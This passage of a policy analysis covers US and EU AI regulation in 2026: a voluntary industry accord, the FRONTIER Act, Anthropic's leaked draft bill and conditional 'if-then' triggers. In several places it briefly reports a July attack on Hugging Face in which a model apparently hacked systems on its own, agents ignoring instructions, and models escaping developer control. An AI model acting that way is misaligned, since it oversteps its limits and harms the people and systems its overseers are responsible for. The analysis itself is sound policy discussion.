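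*Fortune* attributes the difference to events over the summer. According to the account Kahn summarises, coverage of the Hugging Face attack and other episodes of "rogue AI" had made people willing to discuss loss of control, and many had by then used AI agents themselves. The claim that AI might act against its makers' wishes sounds less strange to someone who has read about such a case or watched an agent ignore an instruction.

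The accord's wording supports this explanation. Its first layer covers models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino connects that wording to disclosures by three of the companies that signed. By 10 September, senators from both parties had also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Officials responding only to Coxon's fear of extinction would have had less reason to single out hacking by models.

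The main problem with *Fortune*'s account is timing. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, but no accord or comparable outcry in Congress followed in the next several weeks. The incidents seem to have prepared the public but not to have been enough to set off the reaction. The letter set it off, though it might have failed a year earlier. The two explanations together therefore explain the events better than either does alone. A single episode cannot prove this, since almost any two earlier events could be made to fit such a story afterwards.

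Sacks's explanation is political, but some facts make it understandable. Coxon's former colleagues supported him quickly, and within days Amodei had a detailed plan ready that included an antitrust exemption and evaluators in the office. Amodei had wanted slower frontier development for some time, and an agreed slowdown can protect companies that are already ahead. Coxon's sacrifice is also hard to value. At many start-ups an employee earns no shares in the first year, so after four months he may have given up a promise of shares rather than shares he already owned.

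Other facts count against Sacks. Anthropic was about to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion, according to its leaked prospectus, and few companies would plan for their own staff to say publicly just before such a sale that the product might kill everyone. The letter also made Trump angry with Anthropic while it was trying to repair its relations with his government. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued similar warnings, and Altman, a bitter rival of Amodei, also supported a slowdown. Employees who share a belief don't need instructions to repeat it after a colleague's post has spread around the world. To prove his point, Sacks would need messages or payments from before 8 September, and none seem to have become public. The attack on Hugging Face happened whether or not he is right about the letter.

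The coming share sales may have given reporters a reason to take an insider's warning seriously, because investors would want to know about it. They may also have given the companies a reason to sign. A page of promises about audits is an easy way to reassure customers and investors, and a company with $2 trillion at stake would much prefer that to an unpredictable new law. This helps explain why six rivals could agree so fast, but it does little to explain why Trump wanted the agreement.

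Years of advocacy help explain which measures officials chose in September, but cannot explain why they acted then, since advocates had been campaigning all along. Outside evaluation and tests for cyber and biological danger were already familiar ideas, and Lieu had introduced his off-switch bill well before the letter. This fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows. However, the accord does not include what many advocates wanted most, a slowdown or a binding law.

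The administration's preferences explain that absence better than any of the five possible causes. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them on the day of the signing. Trump had said he would not "stifle" the technology. A voluntary accord is convenient for a president who opposes new rules but faces a frightened public five weeks before an election. Alarm probably created the demand for a response, and the people in power chose self-regulation.

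Dated drafts of the accord would help show how important the letter was. It would look much less important if officials had begun writing the accord in August, after the Hugging Face attack, and more important if the first draft dated from the second week of September.

### Quick promises and slow rules

| Step | Date | Days after the AGI claim | New duty on AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dozens of members of Congress call for action | By 11 September 2026 | 8 | No |
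| Companies sign the accord | 29 September 2026 | 26 | No; voluntary |
| Trump renames AI in official use | 29 September 2026 | 26 | No; it applies to federal agencies |
| Trump announces the task force | 4 October 2026 | 31 | No |
| Task force adopts its charter | 15 October 2026 | 42 | No |
| The 120-day period ends | 12 February 2027 | 162 | Not yet known |

The American government acted quickly compared with 2023, when the voluntary commitments came almost eight months after ChatGPT's release. The accord took three weeks if counted from Coxon's letter, but more than two months if counted from the July attack that its wording seems to reflect.

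The accord also came together quickly because it left out the definitions that a binding rule needs. Such a rule has to say which companies it covers, what counts as a failure and who can impose a penalty, and each definition gives someone a reason to object. Trump needed only six signatures and avoided the disputes that have held up privacy law in Congress for years, but whoever writes the next text will have to deal with them.

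The accord is modest, but it goes further than the 2023 commitments in one respect. Those dealt mostly with testing models and sharing information, while the accord adds a chain of people inside and outside each company who are responsible for checking that the safeguards work. A future law could build on these checks if the companies carry them out, but if they don't, officials may find out only through another leak or incident.

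No federal law on frontier models seems to have followed by early December. The task force was then 51 days into its 120, and its recommendations should reach Trump around 12 February 2027, about six weeks after a new Congress convenes. That is a better time for legislation than September was, because Congress will have most of two years left instead of four working days, though Coxon's letter will be five months old by then.

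## Writing rules before the next announcement

The White House task force should finish its recommendations in February 2027, but nobody knows when the next alarming announcement will come or what it will be about. Legislators who want a rule in place before it comes face a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but knows too little to decide what to change. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology as it is and resist changes.

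AI policy has moved unusually fast from a time when officials had little evidence to one when a company is proposing its own regulation. When American officials chose a threshold of 10^26 training operations in 2023, they could only guess how compute would relate to danger, and by 2026 some record-setting models fell below it. The evidence was far better by October 2026, but Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, was already offering Congress its own draft of the law that would regulate it.

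Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct.

### Acting now, waiting or setting a condition

Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the main AI safety bill before Congress, wants to act now because "the window to get AI policy right is closing", as quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office. A better reason is that a government that waits for evidence may not get much more of it. One of the people who devised the bill's auditing model argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that outsiders rely almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them. If that is right, more evidence depends on developers, who have little reason to produce it until a law makes them.

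The objection is that an early law can be worse than none. LawAI, a legal research group, called the June draft of the same bill the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it as written. The group wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

People who would rather wait point out that a statute locks in what legislators understood when they wrote it. A law from 2023 would probably have ignored harnesses and teams of agents, which matter a lot now. Early rules also cost money. Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* complained of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". But waiting does not guarantee a better-informed law. If another scare comes before Congress has acted, it may take whatever text is at hand and pass it within weeks, as it did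 after the September 11 attacks.

A legislature can also pass a rule now that takes effect only when someone establishes a stated fact. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out this idea, under which a developer must have certain safeguards if its model gains a certain dangerous ability. People who disagree about whether the danger is coming can still agree on what to do if it comes, and those who expect it never to come give up little by voting for the rule.

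American bank regulators have worked under such a rule since the early 1990s. In the 1980s they had let insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, which made the eventual losses much larger. Congress responded with a 1991 law that normally gives regulators 90 days to put a bank into receivership once its capital falls to 2% of its assets. The law removed an excuse for delay, but it depends on capital being measured accurately. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised in March 2023, when depositors rushed to withdraw their money and it collapsed within days.

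Measurements of AI are far less settled than a bank's accounts. Anyone drafting a conditional rule would also have to guess which ability will matter. And a developer that expects a positive test to bring restrictions has a reason not to run the test.

### What a conditional rule has to contain

The rule needs to be triggered by a fact that a judge could recognise, such as an amount of compute, a score on a named test, an incident, or a finding that a model can do something specific. "AGI" would be a poor trigger because a developer could honestly deny that its model qualified. If a law specifies no such fact, officials decide case by case and companies can't tell what will lead to an order, as happened with the June controls on Anthropic's models.

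Someone then has to decide whether the legal trigger has been met. The developer usually knows first but may lose money by saying so. A private evaluator can be quick if it has staff and access, though the developer often pays it. Government testers are more independent but can take months. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at first let OpenAI's own board, an interested party, decide whether AGI had been reached. If a law doesn't name who decides, each side will hire its own experts and the duty may never start.

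The action can be as mild as notifying an agency or giving testers access, or as severe as stopping a release or the company's internal use of a model. It should fit the fact that triggered it. A finding about hacking is a good reason to limit hacking functions but a poor reason to take a tutoring service offline. If the law does not specify an action, officials have to improvise in a crisis. They may put off a decision, as the savings regulators did, or use a tool designed for something else, as the Commerce Department did with export law.

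The rules need deadlines for testing as well as for the response. Without them, a model may be obsolete before anyone restricts it. But if testers need a month to confirm an ability and have only a week, they will have to guess or rely on the developer's figures.

A right of appeal protects a company from an official's mistake or grudge. Legislators have to choose whether the restriction applies while the appeal is pending. Suspending it could let a company with good lawyers keep a dangerous model online for months, but enforcing it means a mistaken order can do a lot of damage before a judge corrects it. Leaving out the appeal may not make a rule stronger, because courts can overturn an order issued without a proper hearing, as German courts did with the shutdown of the Biblis nuclear plant.

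An expiry date can apply to a single order or to a whole law. If an order lapses after three months, officials must show that the danger still exists to renew it. If a law lapses after a few years, legislators must review how it has worked, which suits a fast-changing subject. The June draft's override of state laws would have ended after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The drawback is that opponents can end a useful law just by blocking its renewal. Without an expiry date, though, a mistaken rule stays in force until there are enough votes to repeal it.

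### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier-safety bill before Congress in the autumn of 2026 was H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. BillTrack50 lists three sponsors from each party. The leading Democrat, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, had published the first draft with Obernolte in June. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the draft appeared soon after Illinois legislators passed their own frontier-AI bill.

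LegiScan, which tracks legislation, listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the science committee. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Congress therefore had a finished text when alarm spread among its members that month, but the leaders who control the floor had not taken it up. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

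The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private organisations to examine AI companies. A developer would have to hire one of these organisations if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

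The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The bill sets out this emergency power step by step:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. It takes effect when the developer receives it.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
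3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
4. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making new findings.

Every order must state what would end it, and Congress must receive a copy within three days.

Under this bill, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The June shutdown of Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar order could also end before an ordinary court review. But the Secretary would first have to identify an imminent catastrophic risk and give Congress the reasons, which is much more than the department did in June.

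The compute threshold is a weaker part of the bill. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it to cover powerful models trained more efficiently. The published text also misprints the number as "10✖26", which is 260. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives the correct figure.

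The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. A court might read the ban on "new" obligations as sparing existing laws, but the sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill no longer includes the June draft's three-year limit.

The bill could also leave a period when states cannot enforce their own laws and the federal replacements do not yet apply. The override has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish the required risk framework. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would not need an evaluator until a year after the first suitable one got its licence. If that licence came on the day the rules were due, the duty to hire an evaluator would begin about 18 months after the bill became law.

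### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so the drafts differ mainly in who acts and how.

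| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a licence, which Commerce can revoke | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who blocks a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
| Role of judges | Review final orders and overturn them only if arbitrary or unlawful | Decide before any block, without deference to Commerce |
| Changes officials can make | Write and update standards; raise the compute threshold | None to standards for evaluators or models |
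| State law | Overrides duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides similar duties and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill requires a judge to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also criticises the bill as rigid, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators and, with state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

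Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that do AI research.

Anthropic at first defended the text. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies" the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the text's language on state law was "not precise enough" and would change. On 7 December, Dario Amodei said his staff had exceeded their task after some congressional offices asked for wording, and he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

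The critics have the better argument on licensing. Under both bills the developer could choose and pay its evaluator, so the threat of losing a licence would be the main deterrent to a lenient audit. Fathom, a group that helped devise the licensing model, stresses that the government could revoke an evaluator's licence for poor work. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likes the arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date.

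Requiring a court order is easier to defend. Commerce published no evidence for its June order, and a judge would probably have refused to issue it. Federal judges can also issue temporary orders within days, or hours if necessary. Calvin's point about one-sided harms is weaker than it sounds, because Commerce would already have had to show the judge that the model was dangerous.

Evidence about a new ability is scarcest in the first days, so a judge who gave no deference to Commerce might refuse to act just when a model was spreading through the economy. Letting the Secretary act first seems better for a model already on sale, provided a court can review the order within a week or two. The FRONTIER Act would be fairer with that change, and still much faster than Anthropic's draft.

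### Two rules that did not stay as written

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to be able to shut them down completely, made outside audits mandatory from 2026, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts to study the subject, and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

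SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold, although Newsom had objected to judging models by size. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on risky releases. Opposition from technology companies, which had fought SB 1047 hard, therefore explains the difference between the two bills better than Newsom's stated objection does.

Legislators returned to the subject without a new scandal, which suggests that a lost vote need not be final. But the law lost some of its strongest parts during the year's delay, and at least one of those losses soon mattered. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. That probably describes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 may not cover. The FRONTIER Act would restore a similar requirement, since it counts any loss of control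 of a frontier model as a reportable incident.

The European Union had passed its AI law, but the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, had not yet started. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and European leaders had become more worried about competitiveness. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, and no later than a fixed date.

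Legislators instead moved the high-risk duties to fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

The same amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal did not include this ban. Around the New Year, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some children on his social network. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

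A scandal with identifiable victims led to a new prohibition in less than a year, while duties that few voters had heard of were delayed by 12 to 16 months. Negotiators could respond to the scandal quickly because they were already negotiating an amendment. Without one, the ban would have needed a new proposal and probably taken much longer.

The postponement shows that a duty is easy to delay before it starts, because nobody yet enforces it and many companies have not yet paid to comply. By contrast, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule a year later. A conditional rule might lie unused for much longer than the high-risk duties did. Drafters could protect it by adding a small duty that starts at once, such as sending yearly test results to a named agency. The agency would then have staff who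 knew the subject and a reason to defend the rule.

### A trigger drafted for GPT-6 Astra

A rule based on an independently confirmed hacking ability could fit into one paragraph:

> If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or an allied government's testing institute confirms that a general-purpose AI model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, the developer must, within 7 days, limit the model's advanced hacking functions to users the Secretary of Commerce has approved. The developer may appeal to a federal court, which must rule within 21 days, but the limit applies during the appeal. The limit ends after 90 days unless a testing institute confirms the ability again. This rule expires after three years.

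If this had been American law throughout 2026, Britain's AISI publishing its confirmation on 1 December would have given OpenAI until 8 December to limit the functions. By then Astra had been on sale for 96 days. If OpenAI appealed that day, the court would have to rule by 29 December. Without a new confirmation, a limit that began on 8 December would end on 8 March 2027.

If the developer's own rating were enough, the limit would have begun by 8 September, 91 days earlier, because OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity. A stricter version could start the countdown when a developer says it cannot rule out the ability, as OpenAI did on 7 August.

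| Fact that starts the clock | Date | Limit begins by | Compared with the launch on 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cannot rule out the ability | 7 August | 14 August | 20 days before |
| OpenAI rates the model "critical" | 1 September | 8 September | 5 days after |
| A government institute confirms the ability | 1 December | 8 December | 96 days after |

The earlier dates look much better, but they depend on OpenAI's candour. OpenAI published its rating when no such rule existed. A company that expected the same words to restrict its product might choose easier tests, or describe identical results as only "high". The stricter version would make this problem worse, because it would penalise a company for admitting uncertainty.

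Independent confirmation can also be disputed. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that AISI's simulated network was not "well-defended" because it had no active defenders. The drafters could prevent many such disputes by letting the testing institutes publish their test conditions in advance.

A two-stage rule would suit these dates better. The developer's rating would start a 90-day limit, and only an independent confirmation could extend it. For Astra, the limit would have run from 8 September to 7 December, and AISI's confirmation would have arrived six days before it expired. A first stage of 45 days, the length of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, would have ended on 23 October, 39 days before AISI reported.

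Companies would still have an incentive to underrate their models, though a 90-day limit is easier to accept than an indefinite one, and a heavy fine for hiding test results would help. Faster testing would help more. If AISI's network had been ready at the launch, the institute could have tested Astra in about four days, as it did Astra's successor, and written up the results in another week. Even the version that requires independent confirmation would then have limited the model by 21 September, 18 days after it went on sale.
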